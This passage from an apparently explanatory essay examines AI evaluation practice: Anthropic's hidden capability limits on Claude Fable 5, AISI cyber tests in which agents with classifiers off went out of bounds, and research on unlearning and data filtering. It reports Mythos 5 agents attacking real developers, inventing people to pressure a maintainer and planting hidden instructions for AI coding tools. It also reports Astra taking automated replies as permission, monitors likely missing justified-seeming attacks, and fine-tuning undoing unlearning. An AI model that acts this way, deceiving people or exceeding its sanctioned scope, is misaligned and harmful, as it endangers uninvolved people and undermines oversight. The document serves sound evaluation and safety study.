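Protests began within hours, and Goldman (2026) collects them in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research, so the frontier would keep advancing and the imbalance of power would grow.

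Some of these objections apply equally to a visible restriction. *Behold Mythos!*, another DeepLearning.AI article, compares the restriction to Microsoft forbidding the use of Windows to develop competing applications. Other objections were about the secrecy. In *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, his own essay for Interconnects, Lambert accepts that Anthropic was entitled to use visible filters for hacking and biology, and was consistent in doing so, but treats the hidden filter as the damaging part.

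The most practical objection in *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* is that users can't report false positives they can't see. User complaints about blocked harmless requests had helped Anthropic make earlier classifiers more precise. Anthropic could also have widened a hidden restriction without anyone outside the company noticing. AI safety researchers were already hesitant to use Fable, because much of their work resembles frontier development and they couldn't tell whether the restriction would affect it.

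On 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic told Fortune that it would make the restriction visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said. The company revised the system card on 11 June and began to roll out the change that week. Flagged requests now went to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged requests about hacking and biology already did.

A visible safeguard has to cover more requests to resist probing, so Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives after the change. One commenter on the essay reported being switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine learning paper. The commenter thought the work was good and wouldn't have known about the switch without the notice. Willison welcomed the visibility but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction on AI development.

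### Why secrecy defeats outside evaluation

With a visible fallback, an evaluator can count the flagged tasks, score them separately from the rest, and test Opus 4.8 by itself. If the restriction is hidden, she can measure only S, and doesn't know q or the two scores that determine S. A result of 79.6 could come from an unrestricted model, from one that scores 80 but drops to 70 on 4% of the tasks, or from one that scores 82 but drops to 70 on 20% of them. More testing makes her estimate of S more precise, but doesn't show which of these is true.

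The distortion would have been tiny on most benchmarks. With q at 0.03%, even a gap of 80 points between the full and weakened model lowers the average by only 0.02 points. The distortion could have been much larger on tests of whether a model can do AI research, because they may consist almost entirely of the requests that Anthropic meant to target. Governments and independent researchers need such tests to judge how close AI systems are to speeding up their own development. An outside team might have found Fable 5 mediocre at designing a training system and concluded that such a speed-up was still far off, while Anthropic's staff used the same model at full strength.

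The paragraph in the system card helped somewhat. It gave evaluators reason to doubt poor results on this kind of work, but it did not identify which results were suspect, so they would have had to doubt every failure in the field.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* compares the weakened model to one that sandbags. Anthropic could have lifted the restriction for selected evaluators, but everyone else would have faced nearly the same problem that sandbagging creates.

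An evaluator could still have looked for indirect evidence by giving Fable the same engineering problem in two versions, one that mentioned training a frontier model and one that disguised the purpose, and comparing the results. She would have needed about 300 attempts at each version to distinguish an 80% success rate from a 70% one with reasonable confidence. A difference would suggest that the restriction was active, unless the disguise had also made the problem easier. If there was no difference, the restriction might still have been active on both versions, because the classifier could have detected the disguised purpose.

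Another commenter argued that Chinese developers would quickly learn to recognise the weakened answers and treat them as refusals. A third doubted this, because someone who has never seen the model's full-strength answers has nothing to compare the weakened ones with. Most outside evaluators would also have lacked that comparison.

### What the later releases kept

Anthropic kept this paired arrangement for the September versions. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes them as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone, while Mythos 5.1 is available only through trusted access programmes. Mythos 5.1 still has safeguards, but Anthropic designed them to allow work in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

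Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.1 with fallback to either Opus 4.8 or the newer Opus 5, and found that the fallback models produced about 4% of the output tokens, the small pieces of text a model generates. The earlier figure of 8% for Fable 5 was a share of tasks, so the two figures don't show whether the classifiers fired less often for Fable 5.1.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026), and they again share one underlying model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that blocked cyber requests go to Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests go to Opus 5. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, and it says the safeguards are just as robust. Fewer blocks mean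 a lower q, so Fable's scores with fallback could rise between versions even if the underlying model did not improve.

The fallback model can also outperform the one it replaces on some tasks. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes Opus 5, released in July, as cheaper to run than Fable 5 and better at many tasks. Artificial Analysis placed it more than 100 rating points ahead of Fable 5 on a revised version of GDPval-AA. On such tasks, sending a request to Opus 5 instead of Fable 5 could raise the mixed score.

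The Opus models are also restricted. Help Net Security reports results from an Anthropic test in which models try to rediscover 1,829 published software vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, and Opus 5.5 found 81.3% "with safeguards disabled". Opus 5.5 may therefore find fewer vulnerabilities for customers who use it with safeguards on.

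## Testing with the safeguards switched off

A developer can turn off its own filters to test a model, but an outside evaluator has to ask the developer for that access. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has voluntary agreements with the major AI companies and can test new models with some of their safeguards disabled. In one of these tests, in July 2026, AISI assigned AI agents (models that use software tools to work through long tasks on their own) to attack a simulated network, but some of them targeted real people on the internet.

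### What an unrestricted test requires

Evaluators want to test models without safeguards because filters can hide nearly everything a test is meant to measure, as happened when Anthropic tested Fable 5's hacking ability. Anthropic says running models without their cyber safeguards is standard for cybersecurity evaluations.

Turning off the classifiers doesn't remove the refusals trained into the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a model released in September 2026, shows how much these refusals can affect a score. One of its tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical obstacles to creating a biological threat. Astra scored 63.33%, but it refused many of the questions or deliberately answered them only in part. If all of those count as correct, its score is 90%, which is above the 80% warning threshold that OpenAI based on experts' answers.

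Rounded to whole questions, Astra answered 38 correctly and refused 16. It needed 48 correct answers to reach the threshold, so the result depends on whether it could have answered at least 10 of the refused questions correctly. Guessing among four options would have got it about 4. If it had done as well on them as on the other 44 questions, it would have got about 14. OpenAI cautiously treats the model as above the threshold. With a helpful-only version, an evaluator could ask the 16 questions and count the correct answers.

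The evaluator also has to give the model enough resources. A human attacker can download tools and look things up, so a model without internet access has a handicap that a real attacker wouldn't. Long attacks also take a lot of computing. AISI allowed Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens on its simulated networks, and the model's results were still improving as it approached that limit.

A company that tests only with its filters on will also have trouble meeting the standard in the EU's 2025 code of practice, which bases elicitation on what likely misusers could get the model to do. Some misusers will find a jailbreak and a few might steal the model's parameters, and the filters wouldn't stop either group.

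### Ten runs out of 122

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking practice. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI tested seven models on them in 122 runs. According to OpenAI (2026), each agent had to break into three connected environments and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Its instructions listed the networks it could attack and several systems it had to leave alone. AISI had switched off the companies' cyber classifiers and left internet access on.

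On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff found that an agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. They stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. In the records, they found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the runs. Two of the actions came from a single Sol run, and the other nine runs were Mythos 5's.

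| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 therefore went out of bounds in about 21% of its runs, and Sol in about 3%. If these ten runs had fallen at random among the two models' 78, Mythos 5 would have had nine or more of them only about 2% of the time. But this calculation assumes the runs were independent, and they weren't. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with accounts they could reuse, and later agents found and used them. Sol used an access token that another company's agent had left in public. AISI also traces most of the 19 actions to a sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent. The 21% is therefore a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would go out of bounds if every run started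 fresh.

That agent attempted a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that the target is likely to download and trust. It submitted malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. It also sent messages to real people and planted hidden instructions for AI coding tools to pick up. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that two of its targets were developers with no connection to the test. The agent chose them because of coincidental matches in keywords and domain names.

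Sol's actions were milder. It registered accounts with outside services and made a server on its test machine reachable from the internet. The server contained attack code meant for the simulated network, but the setup didn't work.

AISI found no evidence that any of this caused real harm. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. AISI concedes that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant, because no technical barrier would have reliably stopped a more capable agent.

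### Why the agents went out of bounds

No agent broke out of AISI's sandbox, the environment that separates a test from the institute's other systems. In the attack on Hugging Face earlier that month, by contrast, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal evaluation. In Anthropic's own incidents, the models reached the internet through an outside firm's mistake, while AISI had connected Mythos 5 on purpose (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

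The agent broke the rules partly because AISI had misconfigured the prompt in a number of runs, and the agent wrongly believed that it could not solve the challenge any other way. But AISI doesn't consider this a full explanation, because in some runs the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly and broke the rules anyway.

The instructions also didn't specify how the agents could use the internet or forbid them to deceive people. AISI explains that it hadn't previously been clear that models with safety training needed such instructions. But it had some warning from its own study, published four days before the test began and covered in Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Every model in the study tried to cheat on AISI's hacking evaluations at least some of the time, by taking an action that was out of scope or explicitly prohibited. Sol did so in 12.6% of runs,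 and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. AISI admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and was too slow to revisit that judgement.

It is less clear whether Mythos 5 knew that its targets were real. iTnews quotes a passage in which the agent reasoned that GitHub, the site hosting the project, was more likely to be "genuinely real". The agent then seems to have decided that the developers were part of the exercise. In its first report, AISI called the evidence mixed and cautioned that it had seen a small number of events under very specific conditions.

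In October, AISI and Anthropic investigated further by restarting the attack partway through. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes AISI's method. Researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. They repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the attack rate didn't fall. The model would agree that an attack would do harm and then carry it out. It also mistook real targets for simulated ones, but never the reverse.

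Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. Every replay began at a chosen point in a run that had already gone wrong, so 83% isn't the rate at which Mythos 5 attacks real projects in general. But Anthropic tested all four models under similar conditions, so the absence of classifiers can't explain the difference between them, and Mythos 5 was apparently more prone to attack.

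### The same attack in a simulation

An evaluator who simulates the internet too can look for this behaviour without endangering anyone. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra this way before its release, with the classifiers off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that 29.2% of Astra's runs included a completed supply-chain attack that nobody had sanctioned. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never completed one.

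Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

The two percentages don't show how much more willing Astra was to attack, because completing an attack also takes skill. The same percentages could arise if Sol had tried as often as Astra but succeeded about a fifth as often. However, AISI reports that Astra engaged in various kinds of unsanctioned attack activity at a higher rate than the older models, which suggests that willingness accounts for part of the gap.

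OpenAI's own test ranked the two models the other way round. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built an evaluation to see whether a model would exceed its permitted scope when a task was difficult or impossible. Without production safeguards, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. A model's behaviour can evidently differ sharply between sets of scenarios, so any claim that Astra is simply better or worse behaved than Sol deserves caution.

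OpenAI's system card for Astra also contains a lower figure from AISI. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra pursued attacks on simulated open-source projects in 60 of 499 samples, or 12%, when the instructions didn't mention whether it could use the internet. When the instructions prohibited internet use, it pursued attacks in 2 of 500 samples, or 0.4%.

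Neither Gooding nor Help Net Security explains why one figure is 12% and the other 29.2%. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. AISI's percentages for Astra and Sol are consistent with 14 and 3 attacks in 48 runs each. If those were the sample sizes, Astra's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 43%, which excludes 12%, and a larger sample would narrow the range. A stricter definition doesn't explain the difference either, because the 29.2% figure counts only completed attacks, which should make it lower, not higher.

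AISI probably used different scenarios or instructions for the two figures. Gooding mentions that AISI also examined a subset of cases chosen because Astra was more likely to exceed its scope in them, which would produce a higher rate. Either way, neither percentage is a fixed property of the model. An explicit ban on internet use cut the 12% rate by a factor of thirty. But in the test that Help Net Security describes, Astra still occasionally completed attacks even after AISI rewrote the instructions to limit it to the listed, local systems.

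The main weakness of a simulation is that the model may notice it. In the system card test, other AI models made up the results of every tool Astra used, and Astra frequently recognised that its surroundings might be simulated, sometimes because it spotted mistakes in those results. If it attacked only because it believed nobody real was involved, the results are weaker evidence about what it would do on the real internet. But a model that forms this belief too easily could also harm real people, since Mythos 5 reasoned that its targets were simulated when they were real people.

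Gooding notes that the version of Astra OpenAI released to customers would review code and help fix flaws, but refused more advanced requests, such as writing a working demonstration of an exploit. OpenAI planned to relax some of these restrictions for defenders through Daybreak, its access programme for security work.

### The protection that a test removes

Companies build cyber classifiers mainly to stop people from misusing a model, but the same classifiers can stop a model that goes out of bounds by itself. An evaluator who switches them off to measure the model's skill also loses this protection. The effect on risk is easiest to see if each safeguard is a separate barrier:

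chance of harm per run = P(agent tries) × P(classifier misses it) × P(network lets it out) × P(people are fooled)

Suppose an agent tries something harmful in 20% of runs, the classifier and the network controls each miss 5% of attempts, and the people the agent contacts are fooled 10% of the time. The chance of harm is then 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 1 in 20,000 runs. With the classifier and network controls off, it is 0.2 × 0.1, or 1 in 50. These numbers are invented, and real barriers aren't independent, since an attack subtle enough to get past a classifier may also fool a person. But AISI did remove two barriers at once in July, which left it relying on strangers' suspicion to prevent harm.

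The evaluator has a good reason to remove the classifiers, because they block the behaviour the test is meant to measure. The reason for opening internet access is weaker. In the example, keeping the classifiers off but restoring the network controls reduces the chance of harm to 1 in 1,000. The evaluator can also put the necessary tools on the test machine in advance, so the agent has less need to look for them.

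Evaluators have also made mistakes with network controls. On 4 August, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken into a real website during a test by Irregular. As with Opus 4.7's break-ins, this happened because the test was online by mistake and its fictional target had a real domain name.

AISI stresses that nobody can buy the models in the configuration it tested, so a test without classifiers doesn't show how dangerous Astra is in the hands of an ordinary customer. However, Anthropic gives Mythos 5 to vetted partners with some classifiers off, and anyone who finds a reliable jailbreak gets something close to what AISI tested.

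### What the institute and the companies changed

After the incident, AISI said it would no longer grant internet access by default and that staff would have to justify it. It began to add finer controls on what agents can reach, monitoring that can block an action during a run, and checks that each task can be solved within the rules. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports that AISI then decided to run future evaluations without internet access. AISI also began searching its records for similar behaviour it might have missed, and had scanned around 40,000 old transcripts by the time of the disclosure, according to iTnews.

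OpenAI announced a review of its work with outside testers, which would cover which evaluations are especially risky, when to grant requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, how to handle credentials, and when to stop a test. OpenAI also changed its own procedures. In its account of preparing Astra for release, it wrote that safeguards for such a model must cover unauthorised action by the model as well as misuse by people, and must also apply during development. According to the system card, OpenAI monitors all internal use of Astra with tools, and the system alerts staff who can stop the work.

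Anthropic searched its records again in two stages, with Claude reviewing the 9.2 million transcripts flagged in the first. The search found the four incidents in its partner's tests that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. Anthropic also said its internal systems would have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in the AISI test immediately. But The Indian Express reports Anthropic as saying that one of its AI monitors would probably have missed the behaviour, because the model's faulty reasoning made the attack seem justified. An evaluator who replaces the classifiers with this kind of monitor may therefore get less protection than expected.

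AISI's hardest hacking test so far gives some idea of what an evaluator loses by turning off the internet. The test, called Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research, and AISI didn't plant any route into it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI ran every attempt with the internet off. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it was able to finish, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Sol failed every time. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

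Without the internet, the models built or repaired their own tools. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168. With a smaller budget, the model might well have failed and appeared to lack the skill. AISI clearly still detected a large advance with the connection closed, but it couldn't measure skills that depend on the connection, such as finding a published tool or winning a stranger's trust.

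AISI regards the results as a minimum for what the models can do, since more computing power, better software around the model or a human partner could all improve them. But the models could do worse against a real company. The simulated network had automated protection but no security staff to notice an intruder and respond, and AISI had turned off a set of Windows defences that didn't work well in the simulation. A router misconfiguration also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to be out of reach at the start. The results are strong evidence of the models' skill, but much weaker evidence of how often an attack would succeed.

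### The case for publishing both scores

Suppose two models each complete 5% of a set of dangerous tasks with their safeguards on. With the safeguards off, one completes 90% and the other 10%. The two are equally safe for customers who don't try to get round the safeguards, but the first is far more dangerous if someone steals the models or finds a way past the safeguards. Publishing only the 5% would hide this danger, and publishing only the 90% would make the first model look much more dangerous than it is in ordinary use. The difference of 85 percentage points shows how much the first model's safety depends on its safeguards, and so how much effort the company should put into protecting them.

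A company could also test both versions on defensive work, such as analysing an attack, to see how much useful help its filters block. Axios reports that Hugging Face analysed the July attack with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, after running into guardrails on American frontier models.

Publishing a large gap between restricted and unrestricted scores could show attackers which model is most worth jailbreaking. This concern is reasonable, but companies already publish many of their unrestricted scores. OpenAI, for example, announced Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which it had measured without production safeguards. Attackers would therefore learn little more about the model's skill from the restricted score. They would learn more about the filters, and a company could reasonably withhold details of which attacks got through.

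A more practical difficulty is that a restricted score depends on how hard the tester tries to get round the safeguards. If the tester makes only plain requests, a filter that blocks them all may look perfect even though a reworded request could get through. The company would have to report the score for plain requests along with how long people spent trying to evade the filters and how successful they were.

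Both scores also have to come from the same model. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI responded to the Zero Energy results by saying that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that the released model has stricter safeguards against high-risk requests. If the released model failed on the same network with its safeguards on, the cause could be the safeguards or some other change before release. To separate the two, AISI would need to test the released model with its safeguards off as well. At the earlier median of $168 a run, 12 runs with safeguards on and 12 with them off would cost about $4,000.

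## Removing dangerous knowledge from a model

AISI needed the companies' help to test their models without filters, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can switch off its filters and train it to stop refusing requests. A restriction on such a model has to keep working after retraining. Some researchers therefore try to make sure the model lacks dangerous knowledge, so that it can't provide any even if it complies with every request.

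Developers can limit a model's dangerous knowledge in two ways. Unlearning alters a model that has already learned the material, while data filtering keeps the material out of the training text. The two kinds of model may score the same on a test, but the filtered one is usually harder to retrain in the dangerous subject.

### How unlearning works

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters so that it predicts text better. Gradient ascent, the simplest form of unlearning, adjusts them in the opposite direction on dangerous texts, so that the model predicts those texts worse. This tends to damage the model's other abilities too, so researchers often combine gradient ascent with ordinary training on harmless text.

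A well-known method from 2024, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), interferes with the model's activations instead. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) describes it as steering the activations towards a random vector, a list of meaningless numbers, whenever the text concerns the target subject. On other text, RMU trains the model to keep its activations unchanged. When the model then reads a question about a dangerous virus, its activations become noise and it can't give a sensible answer. But the facts about the virus could still be stored in its parameters.

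The paper that introduced RMU also introduced WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a test with four-option questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions test knowledge that is fairly harmless in itself but related to what someone making a weapon would need. Random guessing scores 25%, so researchers who use unlearning try to lower a model's score to about that level.

### What a score near chance proves

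Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest blindly. Then

score = k + (1 − k) / 4

On a test with four choices per question, a score of 50% means the model can answer a third of the questions without guessing, and a score of 25% means it can answer none. With 1,000 questions, chance alone can move the score by nearly three points either way, so a model that scores 25% could still be able to answer up to about 4% of them without guessing.

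Such a score is good evidence that the model can't pick out the right answers when asked this way. It is much weaker evidence about what the model would do if someone rephrased the questions, asked them in another language or trained it further. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of unlearning methods, points out that methods that alter the parameters rely on answers to test questions as a sufficient sign of leftover knowledge.

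The formula also assumes that a model without the knowledge guesses at random. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest option scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so a model that scores 50% might know very little biology. A capable model that merely lacked the knowledge would probably score above 25%, because it could still notice which answers look right. A score of 25% may mean that unlearning has disrupted how the model handles anything that resembles biology, which is different from removing the facts.

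O'Brien and colleagues made two versions of the test with answers that are harder to guess. For the first, they dropped every question that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. In the second, which had 1,076 questions, the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others.

### A test for hidden knowledge

If an unlearned model quickly recovers the missing facts when retrained on them, an evaluator can't tell whether the training uncovered old knowledge or taught it again. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) found a way around this problem.

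The researchers chose facts that nobody can work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events in the 20th century. They made the model unlearn all of them, retrained it on four-fifths (628 questions), and tested it on the remaining 157. The retraining couldn't teach the model the remaining answers, so if it could now give them, it must have had them all along.

Deeb and Roger applied three methods to Llama 3, a model with 8 billion parameters: RMU, a form of gradient ascent, and training on wrong answers. In the main comparison, they used only settings that reduced the model's accuracy on other subjects by 5% or less. They measured the result as

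recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts that the model had learned in its original training, including a cleaned-up version of WMDP, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods. Part of that comes from guessing, since a model that knows nothing would still score 25%, which is a recovery rate of 31% if the original model scored 80%. But a recovery rate of 88% would then mean a score of about 70%, so the model would have regained more than four-fifths of the difference between guessing and its original score.

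The researchers also checked that retraining on some facts didn't help with the others. They invented a list of names and birthdays, then trained a model that had never seen it on part of the list. The model's accuracy on the rest never rose above 31%, slightly better than guessing.

The main exception came when Deeb and Roger first taught a model the birthdays through fine-tuning and then made it unlearn them. Two of the three methods then had recovery rates below 35%, close to what guessing would give. Unlearning may therefore work on facts that a model learned late and superficially. Researchers who test their methods only on such facts will probably overestimate how well those methods remove dangerous knowledge, which models mostly learn in their original training.

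A high recovery rate is strong evidence that a method hid the facts, but a low rate doesn't prove that it erased them, because the method might hide each fact separately, and uncovering some would then not uncover the rest. The test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, because practice on some problems teaches a model to solve others.

Later work has mostly confirmed the result. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that a few dozen steps of fine-tuning have consistently undone the leading unlearning methods. Researchers who design more resistant methods often report that their methods withstand thousands of training examples, but when other teams attack those methods, the best withstand only several hundred steps.

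Some knowledge comes back without any relevant training. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, another method that scrambles a model's activations on dangerous text. The protection quickly failed when they fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the dangerous biology. The articles hadn't taught the model the dangerous facts, so it must have kept them.

### The argument over the word "unlearning"

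Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should stop calling most of this work unlearning and reserve the term for removing the influence of a specific set of training data. A method succeeds when the resulting model is nearly indistinguishable from one retrained from scratch on all the other training data. By this definition, RMU scrambles a subject rather than unlearning it, and WMDP measures "capability suppression".

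The distinction matters when training on F has taught the model something general. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a company that trains a model on another firm's worked mathematics solutions without permission and later has to remove their influence. The company could make the model refuse those particular problems, and a test that used only those problems would show complete success, even though the model might still be better at mathematics from having trained on the solutions. Yoon and colleagues therefore want researchers to compare the altered model with the retrained one on new problems as well, and to check whether a little fine-tuning restores more ability in the altered model than in the retrained one.

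Yoon and colleagues accept that retraining a large model is far too expensive, and suggest using a substitute as a reference, such as a smaller retrained model or a saved copy from before the model saw the data. Researchers without such a reference should claim only that the model no longer gives the answers.

Another objection is that a retrained model may still know the supposedly forgotten facts, because the training data D also contains them elsewhere. Yoon and colleagues reply that this is the correct result, since the model learned them from data it was allowed to use. That is reasonable for a copyright or privacy claim, but it doesn't help much with weapons. Knowledge of weapons is equally dangerous whichever document it came from, so their definition is too narrow to be the goal of safety work.

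Their comparison is still very useful for measuring a restriction's effect, because a model retrained without the dangerous material provides a matched model for comparison, which outsiders lacked for Opus 4.7.

### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues trained matched 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on unfiltered text and others on text without most of the material related to biological threats.

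Their full filter worked in two stages. The first searched every document for words on a list that another language model drew up from about 24,000 biology papers. It kept documents with fewer than two of these words, which made up over 90% of the total. In the second stage, a small classifier selected which of the remaining documents to remove. Both stages together used less than 1% as much computing as training the model. For the version of the model with the strongest filter, they skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word search had caught, between 8% and 9% of the total. This removed many harmless documents, but the model did about as well on general tests as the same model trained without filtering.

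The filtered models scored no better than chance on the dangerous biology questions when they had to judge each answer separately. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than one with circuit breaking. Circuit breaking therefore looks more effective if judged by multiple-choice scores alone, though it was much easier to undo than filtering.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the biology papers. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, over ten times as much as the best methods applied after training withstood. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia, which had undone circuit breaking, had no effect on the filtered models.

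In absolute terms, this isn't much protection. Three hundred million tokens is about 0.05% of the models' training data, and each attack took around 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They think a shortage of good training material would be a bigger obstacle, and note that the WMDP questions and papers cost over $200,000 to produce. A cost like that would stop most individuals but not a government.

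The researchers also tested the models with the missing knowledge supplied in the prompt. They had Claude write 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and asked each question both with and without the summary. The filtered models did well when given the summary. A filtered model connected to a search engine might therefore help with much of what it never learned. An evaluator who tests it without documents will underestimate what it can do for a user who has them.

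Circuit breaking prevented the models from using the summaries, so the two methods complement each other. But no combination of methods withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

How much this matters depends on what the model adds. If the answer is in a paper that anyone can find, a person could read it without the model. The more worrying tasks require finding and combining many papers, and a human expert would do better at these than a beginner with the same library. Casper and colleagues know of no test of whether large models differ in the same way.

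O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology, hoping this would make the true facts harder to learn. The false material didn't clearly help, and often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions. They suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. When other teams filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts to help with a weapon, and that it learns these from a small share of documents. It can produce toxic text without special knowledge. Hacking may be harder to filter than biology because it overlaps heavily with ordinary programming.

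### Newer filters on smaller models

The main follow-ups in 2026 used smaller models than *Deep Ignorance* did. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the models' knowledge of biology, a closely related subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects.

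The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model would with about 1/7,000 of the training compute. For a filter that removed whole documents instead, the figure was about 1/30. Both filters had a greater effect on larger models, which is encouraging, but frontier models are far larger than those tested.

Glarou and Jaggi combined filtering with gradient ascent. They trained a model on filtered text, pausing at regular intervals to make it slightly worse at predicting some of the medical documents that the filter had removed. They then counted how many tokens of medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

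| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with gradient ascent during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 170,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 170,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 160,000 | 1,580,000 |
| 1,030 million | 100,000 | 150,000 | 2,090,000 |

For the largest model, gradient ascent during training raised the number about twentyfold, while RMU, applied after training, raised it by only half. If the trend continues, larger models would be even harder to retrain.

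The column for filtering alone is less encouraging. Training on a hundred thousand tokens, about the length of a novel, was enough to make up for the filter in a model with a billion parameters. *Deep Ignorance* reported resistance to 300 million tokens, 3,000 times as many. Much of the difference probably comes from what each team measured. One measured how well the model predicted medical articles, which can improve as the model learns their vocabulary and style, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested whether it could answer specific questions. The two teams also used different subjects, filters and sizes of model, so neither number is a general measure of how much training a filter can withstand.

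*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a training method meant to work without a perfect filter. It concentrates unwanted knowledge in designated parameters, which the developer then removes. In a test with Wikipedia's biology articles, the method gave a better trade-off than filtering between removing biology knowledge and keeping other knowledge. It was also less affected by mislabelled articles, because they still mostly changed the designated parameters.

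*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) challenges the aim of making models ignorant, because dangerous knowledge is often valuable to legitimate scientists. Its method puts a marker before hazardous sentences during training, then teaches the model to answer dangerous questions when the marker is present and refuse when it is absent. This resembles a password-locked model, which shows a skill only when the prompt contains a secret phrase. A company that runs the model itself could reserve the marker for trusted users. The method offers much less protection for an open-weight model, because the downloaded weights would still contain the knowledge.

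### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

A company that runs its own model can correct a mistake after release. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released in August 2025. According to Casper and colleagues, people were later downloading that model over 3 million times a month. Users have already made thousands of versions of open-weight models with the safeguards disabled.

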